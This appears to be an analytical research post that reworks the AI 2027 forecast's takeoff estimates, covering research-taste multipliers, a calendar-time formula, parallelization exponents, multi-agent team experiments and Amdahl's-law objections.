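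A more basic objection is that experiments may limit how much taste is worth. One researcher interviewed by Forethought said that many humans already choose experiments very well, that noise in the results sets an upper limit on the skill, and that past experiments offer little guidance about what to try next. If noise stopped improvement at three times the best human's taste, the multiplier would level off at around 75. Another interviewee thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, which would leave more to gain from picking the few best ones.

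A model that Lifland coded in early 2024 shows how these two views fit together. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. A research team with taste *T* draws *T* of them at random and runs the one with the largest expected gain for the time it takes. Better taste therefore works like considering more ideas, and its value depends on how much the ideas differ.

For illustration, suppose the value of an experiment is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural logarithmic scale. The best of 10 ideas is typically 4.7 times as valuable as a median one, the best of 100 is 12 times as valuable and the best of 1,000 is 26 times. The first tenfold increase in taste multiplies the value of research by 4.7, but the third only doubles it. With a power law, every tenfold increase would multiply the value by about the same factor until the pool of ideas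 ran out. The room for improvement then depends as much on the supply of good experiments as on skill in choosing among them. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw promise in this approach but did not have time to explore it for the forecast.

The AI Futures Project's newer *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still assumes that taste grows exponentially as an AI moves up the human scale, though growth slows near an ultimate limit. One reader commented that they doubted someone nine standard deviations above the median would have research ideas 50 times better. A SIAR would be at about that level if the best human is one in a thousand, or about three standard deviations above the median. The reply cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that taste rises about as steeply between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. This is evidence against taste levelling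 off within the human range, but it covers only the first three of the nine standard deviations.

Greenblatt considered the same extrapolation in the comments on Newman's post. If the gap between the median and best researchers is tenfold, an AI two such gaps above the best would be 100 times better than the best at using compute. Greenblatt found this reasonable because gains don't seem to slow down within the human range, but thought that AI 2027's multipliers were too high. Greenblatt also thought the human-only times were somewhat too long, which partly offsets the effect of lower multipliers on the forecast's dates.

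Measurements of AI research taste can't yet settle the question. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a benchmark in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, with experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. An AI with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, so the benchmark can show AIs catching up with human taste but not exceeding it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't model taste as a separate skill, but warns that takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

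## Converting the multipliers into months

By the forecast's median estimates, getting from a superhuman coder to ASI would take 118 years of research without AI help or new chips. The multipliers reduce that to about a year. A short formula reproduces most of that result and lets a reader calculate how much it changes when one input changes.

### The formula

Lifland told AXRP that dividing human-only time by the multiplier makes a fair comparison, because the labs with and without AI start from the same milestone and have the same ideas left to find. But the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the first stage, so that stage's four years of human-only research would take between about 1.9 and 9.6 months.

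Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the multiplier rises exponentially between milestones. If "exponentially" refers to the share of the work completed, each equal portion of work raises the multiplier by the same percentage. Halfway through the first stage's work it is about 11, the square root of 5 times 25. Each small portion of work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point, and adding up the portions gives:

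T = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

Here T is the calendar time, H is the human-only time, m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the stage, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Stage | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time from the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
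| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |
| Total (before rounding) | 118 years | 5 to 2,000 | 0.85 years | – |

The formula is reconstructed from the forecast's description, not taken from the simulation itself. It leaves out the 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR, in which case the first stage takes no time. Including that chance lowers the first stage's median to about 0.34 years, which rounds to the published 0.3, and gives a 90th percentile of 0.96 years, compared with the published 0.95. If the multiplier instead rose exponentially with calendar time, the stages would take 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11 years, and the last two would no longer match the published values.

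The forecast's 80% interval for human-only time between the SAR and the SIAR is 2.3 to 380 years. That converts to 0.04 to 5.9 calendar years, but the forecast lists 0.04 to 56. Kokotajlo and Lifland probably meant 5.6, since the forecast's 90th-percentile date for the SIAR is 2034.

The total of 0.85 years, or about ten months, is also shorter than the 13 months between the forecast's median dates for the SC and ASI. Each stage has a long tail of slow outcomes, and the median of a sum of such stages is usually larger than the sum of their medians. Newman gave a similar warning in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* when adding up the human-only times. The difference can be large. Lifland told AXRP that in the newer forecast, the median dates for two milestones are three years apart, although the median time between them is about 1.25 years. The 0.85-year total is therefore more useful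 for comparing sets of inputs than for forecasting when ASI would arrive.

### Changing one multiplier at a time

The table shows the total time from SC to ASI when one multiplier changes and everything else stays the same.

| Multiplier changed | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| SC (5) | 1.08 years | 0.72 years |
| SAR (25) | 1.17 years | 0.66 years |
| SIAR (250) | 1.03 years | 0.74 years |
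| ASI (2,000) | 0.90 years | 0.82 years |
| All four | 1.71 years | 0.43 years |

The SAR's multiplier affects the total most because it applies to both the first and second stages, which together take up four-fifths of the time. The ASI's multiplier affects it least because research reaches that speed only at the very end. The forecast's own reasoning also leads to alternative ASI multipliers from 1,400 to 25,000, but choosing between them changes the total by little more than a month. A reader who finds the forecast's figure of 2,000 absurd can cut it heavily and still get a takeoff of about a year.

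The SAR's multiplier matters even more than the table suggests, because Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied it by 10 to get the SIAR's and multiplied that by 8 to get the ASI's. If the SAR's multiplier should have been 12.5 instead of 25, the later ones fall to 125 and 1,000, and the total rises to 1.44 years. The 25 came from a chain of survey answers with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. If the later multipliers are scaled in the same way, takeoff lasts 2.1 years with an SAR multiplier of 8 and less than four months with one of 139.

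A ceiling on the multiplier would slow takeoff further. If the multiplier reached 75 at the SIAR and then stopped rising, takeoff would take 2.1 years in total. If it never rose above 25, takeoff would take about five years, because the last 114 years of human-only research would all proceed at that speed.

The total time also depends on how the multiplier changes between milestones. If it stayed constant until each new milestone was reached, the three stages would take 0.80, 0.76 and 0.38 years, or 1.9 years in all, which is longer than the total with every multiplier halved. If it instead rose linearly with the amount of work completed, the total would be 0.63 years.

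An exponential rise is a reasonable guess if the AIs' research skills improve gradually, but a worse one if the SC lacks a single essential ability, because most of the speedup would then come only when the lab supplied it. The AI Futures Project has already revised a similar assumption in its timelines model, which originally interpolated exponentially between present-day AI and the SC. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) reports that the newer model gives much lower speedups over that period. About half of the difference came from a bug in the old model and half from the choice of interpolation.

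### Uncertainty in the human-only times

Calendar time is proportional to human-only time, so doubling the first stage's four years would add 0.40 years to the total. Halving any single multiplier would add less than that. The first stage contains only 3% of the human-only research but takes nearly half of the calendar time, because AIs speed up research least during that stage.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based the four years on guesses about what the first SC would lack:

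| What separates the SC from an SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) | Calendar time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years | 0 |
| Skills that the lab can teach without more training compute | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) | 2.4 months |
| Skills that take more training compute, and so need more efficient algorithms first | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months |
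| An unsolved scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months |

For example, a research scientist might need to learn from far less data than a coder, and existing methods might not allow that. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a problem to take human researchers years rather than decades, citing the many similar barriers that researchers overcame in a decade of work on game-playing AI. They also argue that most obstacles serious enough to rule out an SAR in 2027 would have ruled out an SC too.

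The six-month estimate for a scientific problem is probably too short. The SC's multiplier of 5 is an average over all AI research. If progress depends on a new idea, faster coding helps less than average, and the multiplier may stay near its starting value until someone has that idea. At a constant multiplier of 5, research that would take humans alone five years would take a full year.

For the later stages, Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from the first by assuming a rate at which ideas get harder to find. At the published multipliers, the resulting 80% interval for the second stage runs from two weeks to almost six years. For the third stage, the human-only interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years converts to between a day and a half and about 1,700 years.

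The simulation held the multipliers fixed, so all the spread in its dates comes from the human-only times. Lifland told AXRP that these times are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask researchers about them.

### Slower forecasts

FutureSearch's slower forecasts came from a very small panel. For the first stage, four forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years, with an interval from 0 to 2.1 years. For the second, three forecasters gave a median of one year, assuming an SAR in 2027, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.1 years. That upper limit is well below the formula's nearly six years, so FutureSearch was slower at the median but gave less weight to a very slow takeoff.

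The panel expected the second stage to be slower, even though it thought the stage required less research. Its median estimate of the human-only time was 11.5 years, compared with 19 in the AI 2027 forecast. At AI 2027's multipliers, 11.5 years of research would take about two months. For that research to take a year, the multiplier would have to average 11.5 over the stage instead of 64. If a SIAR is still ten times as fast as an SAR, the formula gives multipliers of about 4.5 for the SAR and 45 for the SIAR. An SAR would therefore speed up research slightly less than an SC does in the AI 2027 forecast.

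This inference combines separate medians from three people, who may not have had a single scenario in mind. They may also have allowed for delays unrelated to the speed of research. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes the panel's later dates for the SC itself to research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A government that halted a training run would lengthen takeoff without changing the multiplier.

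In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Greenblatt objected that the multipliers are too high and the human-only times too long. These objections partly offset each other. Halving every multiplier doubles the total to 1.7 years, but also cutting every human-only time by a quarter reduces it to 1.3 years. The errors would cancel completely only if the multipliers and the human-only times were overstated by the same factor. Greenblatt did not expect that, and predicted a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027's, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

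Newman had also argued that large projects usually take longer than planned, even when planners allow for this. Greenblatt replied that such delays affect the human-only times but not the multipliers, since a multiplier compares two labs doing the same work and both would face the same difficulties. Greenblatt added that the human-only times were already quite long. Newman wasn't fully persuaded, and suggested that a company might take time to start using its new AIs throughout its research. That delay would affect only the lab with AI, so it would lower the multiplier.

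Some delays may not shrink at all as the AIs improve. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, Schwarz gives an example from before the SC. If a software task takes people six months, and people must produce example solutions or check the AI's work, a lab will struggle to finish training an AI on that task in much less than six months. SARs could do that work themselves, but a lab would still have to train each new model.

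The AI Futures Project added training time to its newer model in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update Uplift and Revenue* (2026) explains that a lab must train a model before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. To allow for other delays that the model might miss, one of the forecasters also required, in 25% of the simulations, at least six months between an AC and an AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

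The formula sets no minimum time for a stage, because it divides all of the work by the multiplier. If each of the three stages also needed one month of training that AI could not shorten, the total would rise from about 10 months to 13. The last stage would grow from just under two months to just under three, and raising the ASI's multiplier could not remove the extra month.

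## Testing how much extra parallel copies add

In the forecast's estimate for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 30 times as many researchers only triple the speed of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at 3 by considering what the extra copies could do if chips limited the number of experiments. Copies could watch each experiment and stop it as soon as another one looked more valuable. They could check designs for errors and think longer about what to try next. Some could work on research that needs few compute-heavy experiments, such as theory.

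Even with unlimited chips, 30 times as many researchers would not make 30 times the progress, partly because they would duplicate each other's work. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which 16 coding agents worked in parallel until they all hit the same large bug, which limited how much the extra agents could add.

Some steps also have to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No matter how many engineers work on it, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

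Larger teams also spend more of their time on coordination. When Zarov and colleagues trained AI agents to work in teams, coordination took 28% of working time with up to four specialists and 34% with up to eight. Finally, copies of one model tend to share blind spots.

### More copies and faster copies

Making every researcher 30 times faster helps more than having 30 times as many. A fast researcher can do 30 pieces of work one after another in the time that 30 ordinary researchers need to do them in parallel. The fast researcher can also use each result in the next one, and doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. In the forecast, 30-fold speed therefore gives a sevenfold gain, while 30 times as many copies give a threefold gain.

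Zarov and colleagues compared a single agent with teams made up of a lead agent and up to eight specialists. When the single agent could produce as much text as a whole team, it achieved about four-fifths of the team's improvement but took about three times as long. Most of the team's benefit therefore came from fitting more thinking into the same time, which a faster agent could also have done.

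### The parallelization exponent

The standard way to describe diminishing returns to extra researchers is a power law:

P = c × N^λ

Here P is the rate of progress, N is the number of researchers, c is a constant and λ is the parallelization exponent. Doubling the rate of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is 0.5. The formula comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones used it in a 1995 model. Economists call the loss from duplicated research "stepping on toes".

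AI 2027 estimates a threefold gain from 30 times as many copies, which implies an exponent of about 0.32 (log 3 / log 30). Its range for the gain, 1.5 to 6, implies exponents from 0.12 to 0.53.

The economic evidence is too scattered to confirm or refute these values. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, along with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research effort by labour, the measure closest to counting copies. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) points out that researchers also have to choose how to measure output, and that many use patents.

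*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a much higher exponent of 0.75, which it calls conservative. At that value, 100 times the effort makes research about 30 times faster. It also cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers comes from a fall in their average ability. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so a growing profession has to recruit less able ones. An AI lab adding copies of its best model would not have this problem, so historical data may understate how useful copies are.

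Greenblatt used an exponent of 0.4 when discussing a thought experiment about companies with different amounts of labour. He described it as about the harshest penalty he had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering.

The table shows what each exponent would mean for the SAR's multiplier, with the rest of the forecast's chain of survey answers unchanged.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Gain from 30 times the copies | SAR multiplier |
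|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, low end | 0.12 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Sequeira and Neves, average | 0.2 | 2.0 | 17 |
| AI 2027, central estimate | 0.32 | 3 | 26 |
| Greenblatt's harsh penalty | 0.4 | 3.9 | 34 |
| AI 2027, high end | 0.53 | 6 | 52 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 12.8 | 111 |

If the later multipliers change in proportion, applying the calendar-time formula to AI 2027's own range for this one factor gives a takeoff of about 6 to 17 months.

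The forecast already discounts extra copies steeply, with a central estimate of 0.32 that is below even Greenblatt's harsh penalty of 0.4. But the forecast's figure includes the effect of scarce chips, while Greenblatt's covers only the difficulty of dividing up work, so the forecast is less cautious than this comparison suggests. Under Greenblatt's figure, 30 times as many copies would be equivalent to researchers working 3.9 times as fast, and those researchers would still have to share the same chips.

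The effects of speed and of dividing up work can be separated using the forecast's own assumptions. With the arithmetic corrected, 30-fold speed gives about 7.7 times the progress, so the exponent for speed is 0.6. A 3.9-fold increase in speed would then yield only 2.3 times the progress. To get a threefold gain, the exponent for dividing up work alone must be about 0.54. That is a milder penalty than Greenblatt's, and close to the 0.5 that the AI Futures Project's newer model uses for coding labour.

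Trammell objects to the constant exponent itself, because it implies that a lab could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers, however primitive its tools. Trammell proposes that the tools available at any moment limit how many researchers a project can usefully employ. Better tools for dividing and combining work, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, raise that limit. If these tools improve as quickly as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions of an intelligence explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or research growth rises to a higher rate and stays there.

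Such a limit would affect AI 2027's multipliers most at the SAR stage, because the later increases come from better research skills rather than more copies.

### Copies that think alike

Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the threefold gain from copies by a penalty of 0.25 to 0.95 for lack of diversity. At its midpoint, the penalty reduces the gain to a factor of 1.5, and at 0.25 it more than cancels the gain. There are reasons to think this penalty is too large.

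One reason is that it partly overlaps with the discount for parallel work. Researchers who think alike are more likely to try the same ideas, and the parallelization exponent already covers duplicated work. By definition, an SAR must also have expertise diverse enough to match other top researchers whose skills complement those of the best one. That diversity should reduce shared blind spots, though it doesn't rule them out.

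On the other hand, today's AI copies seem to lack diversity. Trammell calls this a severe limitation and suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. Trammell expects the problem to be fixable, because neural networks are far easier to alter than human brains, and thinks AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones.

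Giving copies different roles may already help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that tried to speed up GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced kernels with running times 1.9% to 27.5% lower than those from agents that explored independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% lower than those from agents that shared experience but had no roles. In at least one case, therefore, sharing without roles produced slower kernels than not sharing, perhaps because the agents converged on the same ideas. These figures measure the quality of the finished kernels rather than the speed of research, so they can't be used to estimate the diversity penalty.

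Identical copies may also be easier to coordinate than people. As Trammell notes, a new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. The chain of estimates behind the SAR's multiplier includes a penalty for shared blind spots but no separate bonus for easier coordination. A twofold bonus would cancel the penalty at its midpoint.

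Current models don't get this advantage automatically. In experiments by Zarov and colleagues, working in a team raised scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks for the model they had trained for teamwork, but lowered scores on 12 of 16 for two models without that training.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

In July 2026, Trammell wrote that researchers had barely studied how well AI research can be divided up. He proposed giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Several experiments from 2026 come close to this.

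In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to eight agents on 30 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own GPU and could build on the other agents' solutions. The table shows the average percentile the teams would have reached on the competition leaderboards.

| Team | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
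| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents that did not share solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents needed three hours to reach the level that one agent reached in 24. An eightfold speedup from four agents corresponds to an exponent of 1.5, but this estimate is imprecise because the standard errors are nearly four points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a broader search kept the agents from getting stuck on one approach. But going from four agents to eight made no clear difference after the first day, and eight agents that worked without sharing finished barely ahead of one.

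These conditions are more favourable than AI 2027's, because each new agent came with its own chip, whereas OpenBrain's copies would have to share a fixed supply. *ENPIRE* (2026) also reports that larger teams found a successful way of training robots much faster, but each agent had its own robot.

Larger teams show steeper diminishing returns in software engineering. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave agents six hours to reproduce each of five complex programs. On average, one agent's program passed 19.3% of the tests, compared with 20.7% for 8 agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. For the document converter pandoc, one of the five, 8 agents were passing more than 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, and 128 agents by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives an exponent of roughly 0.4.

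Zarov and colleagues trained teams of agents whose results suggest a similar value. Teams of up to nine agents matched one agent's results in a third of the time, using the same amount of text, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. The amount of code a team wrote grew with an exponent of 0.41. The exponent was 0.31 for tasks with a fixed specification and 0.66 for open-ended tasks.

Research is more like the open-ended tasks, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. The calculation also leaves out the lead agent and counts only the specialists, which makes the exponents too low. If output were proportional to the size of the whole team, the same method would give an exponent of 0.73 instead of 1.

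The results are less encouraging for the task closest to the one Trammell proposed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested four parallel agents on four tasks. They beat a single agent's score by 21% in an optimisation contest, but gained nothing on nanochat-autoresearch, where agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Even in the contest, their score rose by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Letting the agents communicate did not prevent such plateaus. On a third task, a team that also periodically cleared its agents' working memory finished 15% ahead of the ordinary parallel agents, which suggests agents can get stuck on their earlier ideas.

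Extra agents can also check one another instead of producing more work. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in existing research and keeps those its agents agree on. Average quality was highest with three agents, at 3.39, compared with 2.97 for one and 3.19 for seven. The best gap found was no better with seven agents than with one.

None of these exponents applies directly to AI 2027. The forecast's 30-fold increase takes OpenBrain from roughly 1,700 researchers to 50,000, whereas most of the experiments start from a single agent, where there is little duplication. More capable agents may also gain less from working together. Zarov and colleagues cite a comparison by Kim and colleagues of 260 arrangements of agents, in which coordination helped less as the individual agent became stronger.

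The best evidence on very large teams is again from software engineering. On pandoc, Zhan and colleagues found that going from 128 agents to 1,024 raised the share of tests passed from 50.9% to 55.1%. OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a group of about 10,000 agents working at once. It did not try the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell from this result how much the other agents added.

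## Testing whether work that resists automation caps the speedup

Running more or faster copies of an AI speeds up only the work that AI can do. If people still have to do some of the work at their usual pace, that part limits the overall speedup. This is Amdahl's law, which *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces to a 1967 paper about parallel processors. In April 2025, Newman used the law to argue that AI 2027's multipliers were too high.

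### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The speedup of the whole, as Duraisamy (2025) writes it in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, is at most:

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI does 99% of a 100-week project instantly, the other 1% still takes a week. The project therefore can't go more than 100 times faster, however good the AI is. In general, the maximum speedup is one divided by the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up. The table applies this formula to AI 2027's multipliers.

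| Milestone | Multiplier | Largest share of the work that can stay at human speed | Hours in a 2,000-hour working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 20% | 400 |
| SAR | 25 | 4% | 80 |
| SIAR | 250 | 0.4% | 8 |
| ASI | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

### Newman's critique

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman describes AI research as many different activities. Besides running experiments, companies collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, check models for safety and try them out informally. Newman expected the list to grow, because subjects such as law and business planning may each need their own training data and ways of grading a model's answers, as well as help from human experts. Some activities will resist automation longer than others, and speedups of 25 to 2,000 are possible only if AI accelerates nearly all of them. Newman called a forecast of 2,000 "pricing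 to perfection" and wrote that, in his experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speedups as small as 2.

Newman also doubted that the forecast's chain of guesses could show how soon AI would master the difficult activities. Its measurements come mainly from benchmarks of self-contained software tasks, and tasks that are easy to benchmark are probably also easy to train an AI to do.

One commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could work in AI's favour, because human research may be slowed by one critical task that people do badly and an AI might do well. Newman replied with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little or no help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times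 faster. The 40 activities would lower the cap further, to about 71 times if AI did them 10 times faster.

The commenter's scenario requires a single task to hold back nearly all human research, and Newman asked which task that could be. But Newman's numbers are also invented, and even if they were right, a cap of 71 or 100 would rule out only the multipliers of 250 and 2,000, leaving the SAR's 25 possible.

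### Adding people to the slow work

The simple form of Amdahl's law assumes that nobody reacts to the bottleneck. A company that automates some of its work can move the people who did it, or the money it spent on them, to the work that remains.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much this helps. In the model, a research team divides a fixed budget among tasks, and a parameter sets how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Amdahl's law corresponds to one value of that parameter, and an earlier study Jones co-wrote estimated about the same value for the median scientific or technological field.

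Suppose AI takes over half of the work at no cost. Only half the work is left, and the freed budget doubles the number of people who can do it. If twice as many people work twice as fast, research goes four times faster, compared with two times under the simple law. In general, moving the budget to the remaining work squares the cap, so if 1% of the work resists automation, research could go up to 10,000 times faster.

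That figure is too high, because it holds only if 100 times as many people would do the slow work 100 times as fast. With Greenblatt's parallelization exponent of 0.4, the cap would be about 630 if 1% of the work resists automation and 2.6 if half does. Extra staff also can't shorten steps that depend on waiting, such as seeing how customers use a new model.

Jones still thinks bottlenecks limit progress. Computers now do statistical calculations in a minute that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up research most in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and much less where experiments make up a large share of the work. AI research involves both software design and experiments.

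### Choosing better experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection in their forecast, where they consider an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at implementing them. If implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, Amdahl's law limits the lab to running at most twice as many experiments. Progress can still go much more than twice as fast if each experiment is also several times as valuable. They conclude that choosing experiments *N* times as valuable multiplies progress by *N*, regardless of the rest of the process.

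Newman replied that this works only if progress is the product of the number of experiments and their quality. When research involves many different activities, excellence at one doesn't always make up for slowness at another. Newman also thought that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire long after it could implement them. That would be too late to help with the earlier stages.

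Lifland answered that the passage in the forecast addressed a cruder version of the objection that ignored such multiplying effects. Lifland didn't expect research taste to lag far behind coding, and considered taste a single, fairly general skill. Lifland asked which skills an AI would be likely to have without the others if taste instead consisted of many separate ones.

Better research taste reduces the slow work that each experiment requires, but not the slow work that grows with progress itself. Every experiment needs debugging, so a lab that learns ten times as much from each experiment needs a tenth of the debugging for the same progress. But a model that becomes useful in medicine may need new medical data and evaluations, however few experiments it took to build.

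For work of the first kind, the reply defends the largest multipliers well. The forecast raises the multiplier from 25 to 250 by assuming tenfold better taste, so the lab needs only a 25-fold speedup from everything else. Up to 4% of the work could then stay at human speed, instead of 0.4%. The limits in the table still apply to work of the second kind.

### What an SAR can do by definition

Greenblatt raised a more basic objection to the critique. If an SAR can do everything the best human researchers do, no human task is left to slow it down. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Greenblatt compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. Greenblatt argued that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, working at 1,000 times human speed, would surely make progress more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematics also involves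 many different activities, so Newman's argument would seem to rule out that speedup too.

Greenblatt then applied the same reasoning to Newman's 200 activities. Even if SARs were no better than people at the 10 difficult ones and extra copies didn't help, the SARs would still work 30 times faster. The 1% of work that capped the speedup at 100 would then take a thirtieth of the time, which would raise the cap to 3,000.

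Newman wondered whether speed would help where quality matters most, since a vast number of fast AIs that choose experiments badly might be worth very little. Greenblatt agreed that such AIs could exist but said they wouldn't count as superhuman AI researchers (SARs). If a person can do something in ten years without waiting for anything external, an equally able AI that is ten times faster can do it in one. The exception is time spent waiting for experiments, which depends on the supply of chips.

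One of the forecast's authors added that an SAR could be worse than people at a few activities, as long as it did the best researcher's whole job 30 times faster. This leaves little room for weaknesses. An AI that did 99% of the job 30 times faster and the other 1% at human speed would finish the whole job only 23 times faster and would not qualify.

Greenblatt summed up the point by suggesting that each milestone describes the AI's weakest relevant skill. Newman agreed, and in a second post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, withdrew the claim that the law would limit research after each milestone. Newman had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do, which would leave out much of the work of producing a better model. Newman still found the largest speedups hard to accept, but said this "could be a failure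 of my intuition".

### Where the objection still applies

Greenblatt accepted that Amdahl's law applies to a superhuman coder (SC), which automates only coding, but wasn't sure it would change the overall forecast much. Under the calendar-time formula, halving the SC's multiplier adds less than three months to takeoff, which supports his doubt.

A multiplier of 5 looks high under the law alone. An SC makes coding about 100 times faster, so coding would have to take up 81% of the work for research to go five times faster. In *When Decades Become Days*, a later essay for general readers, Newman points out that software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and argues that automating 80% of their work would not be nearly enough because progress also depends on chips and data. The forecast's multiplier of 5 therefore depends on the compute savings that Kokotajlo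 and Lifland expect from an SC, and it has little other support under the law if those savings turn out smaller.

Experience at AI companies since then fits this picture of the SC stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as AI wrote more of the code, and cites Amdahl's law. The company has since begun to automate code review. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) applies the law to the people who direct the agents. He argues that one researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that few researchers could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert concludes that self-improvement will not lead to a fast takeoff. This conclusion would follow if people kept directing the work, but an SAR would think of the tasks itself.

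The objection also applies to human-only time. A broad definition of an SAR protects its multiplier but makes an SAR harder to build. Newman argued to Greenblatt that the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 years from SC to SAR is unreasonably short if the definition covers everything that goes into better models, and that the multipliers should be smaller if it covers only what AI researchers typically do.

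Lifland expected the gap between the milestones to be short because an AI that can manage a months-long coding project must already have much of the judgment that less tidy work requires. Coding is easy to automate partly because a computer can check the result, but a project that takes people months offers few checks along the way. In the second post, Newman replied that this makes an SC something close to a general human-level AI, which people would have to build without an SC's help. Lifland's argument therefore supports a short first stage but also implies that it would start later.

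A longer first stage would also lengthen the second, because the forecast calculates the second from the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland usually allow five years of human-only research to get from an automated median researcher to an SAR, which implies 19 years from there to a SIAR. They also work through a case in which the first stage takes ten years, which implies 60 years for the second. At the published multipliers, the second stage would take about 11 months in that case, compared with less than four in the usual one.

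### Which activities count as AI research

The argument from definitions works only if the definitions cover every necessary activity. Lifland told Newman that they should cover everything researchers and engineers at leading companies do to make AIs better at AI research. Lifland's instinct was mostly to leave out work that other people do. The main example was data collection, which Lifland thought should be treated separately but wasn't sure. Lifland had not put much effort into drawing the boundary, and expected it to matter less than Newman did because research taste carries over between fields.

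Greenblatt expected an SAR to be better than people at basically everything except vision, but later softened this to "probably". Greenblatt thought expertise outside machine learning and software would almost never matter, except perhaps for getting data from people, and that even this would eventually become unnecessary. Newman asked whether an AI would have to be a superb writer to improve the next model's creative writing. Greenblatt pointed out that human researchers don't have to be, and thought the text already on the internet would be enough.

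Other commenters raised physical work. Chips and cables fail during large training runs, and technicians have to replace them. An SAR doesn't need to be able to do this, because it isn't part of a researcher's job.

Greenblatt tried to persuade Newman with another thought experiment, which Greenblatt and Lifland develop in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a company with the usual supply of chips but a fifth of the usual staff, none of them better than today's median researcher, and a fiftieth of the time to think and write code. Greenblatt guesses that a normal company would match its progress in at most a tenth of the time. They argue that if worse and slower researchers slow progress that much, better and faster ones should speed it up by a similar amount. Greenblatt's best guess for a fully automated company is a speedup of about 20, close to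 the forecast's 25 for an SAR.

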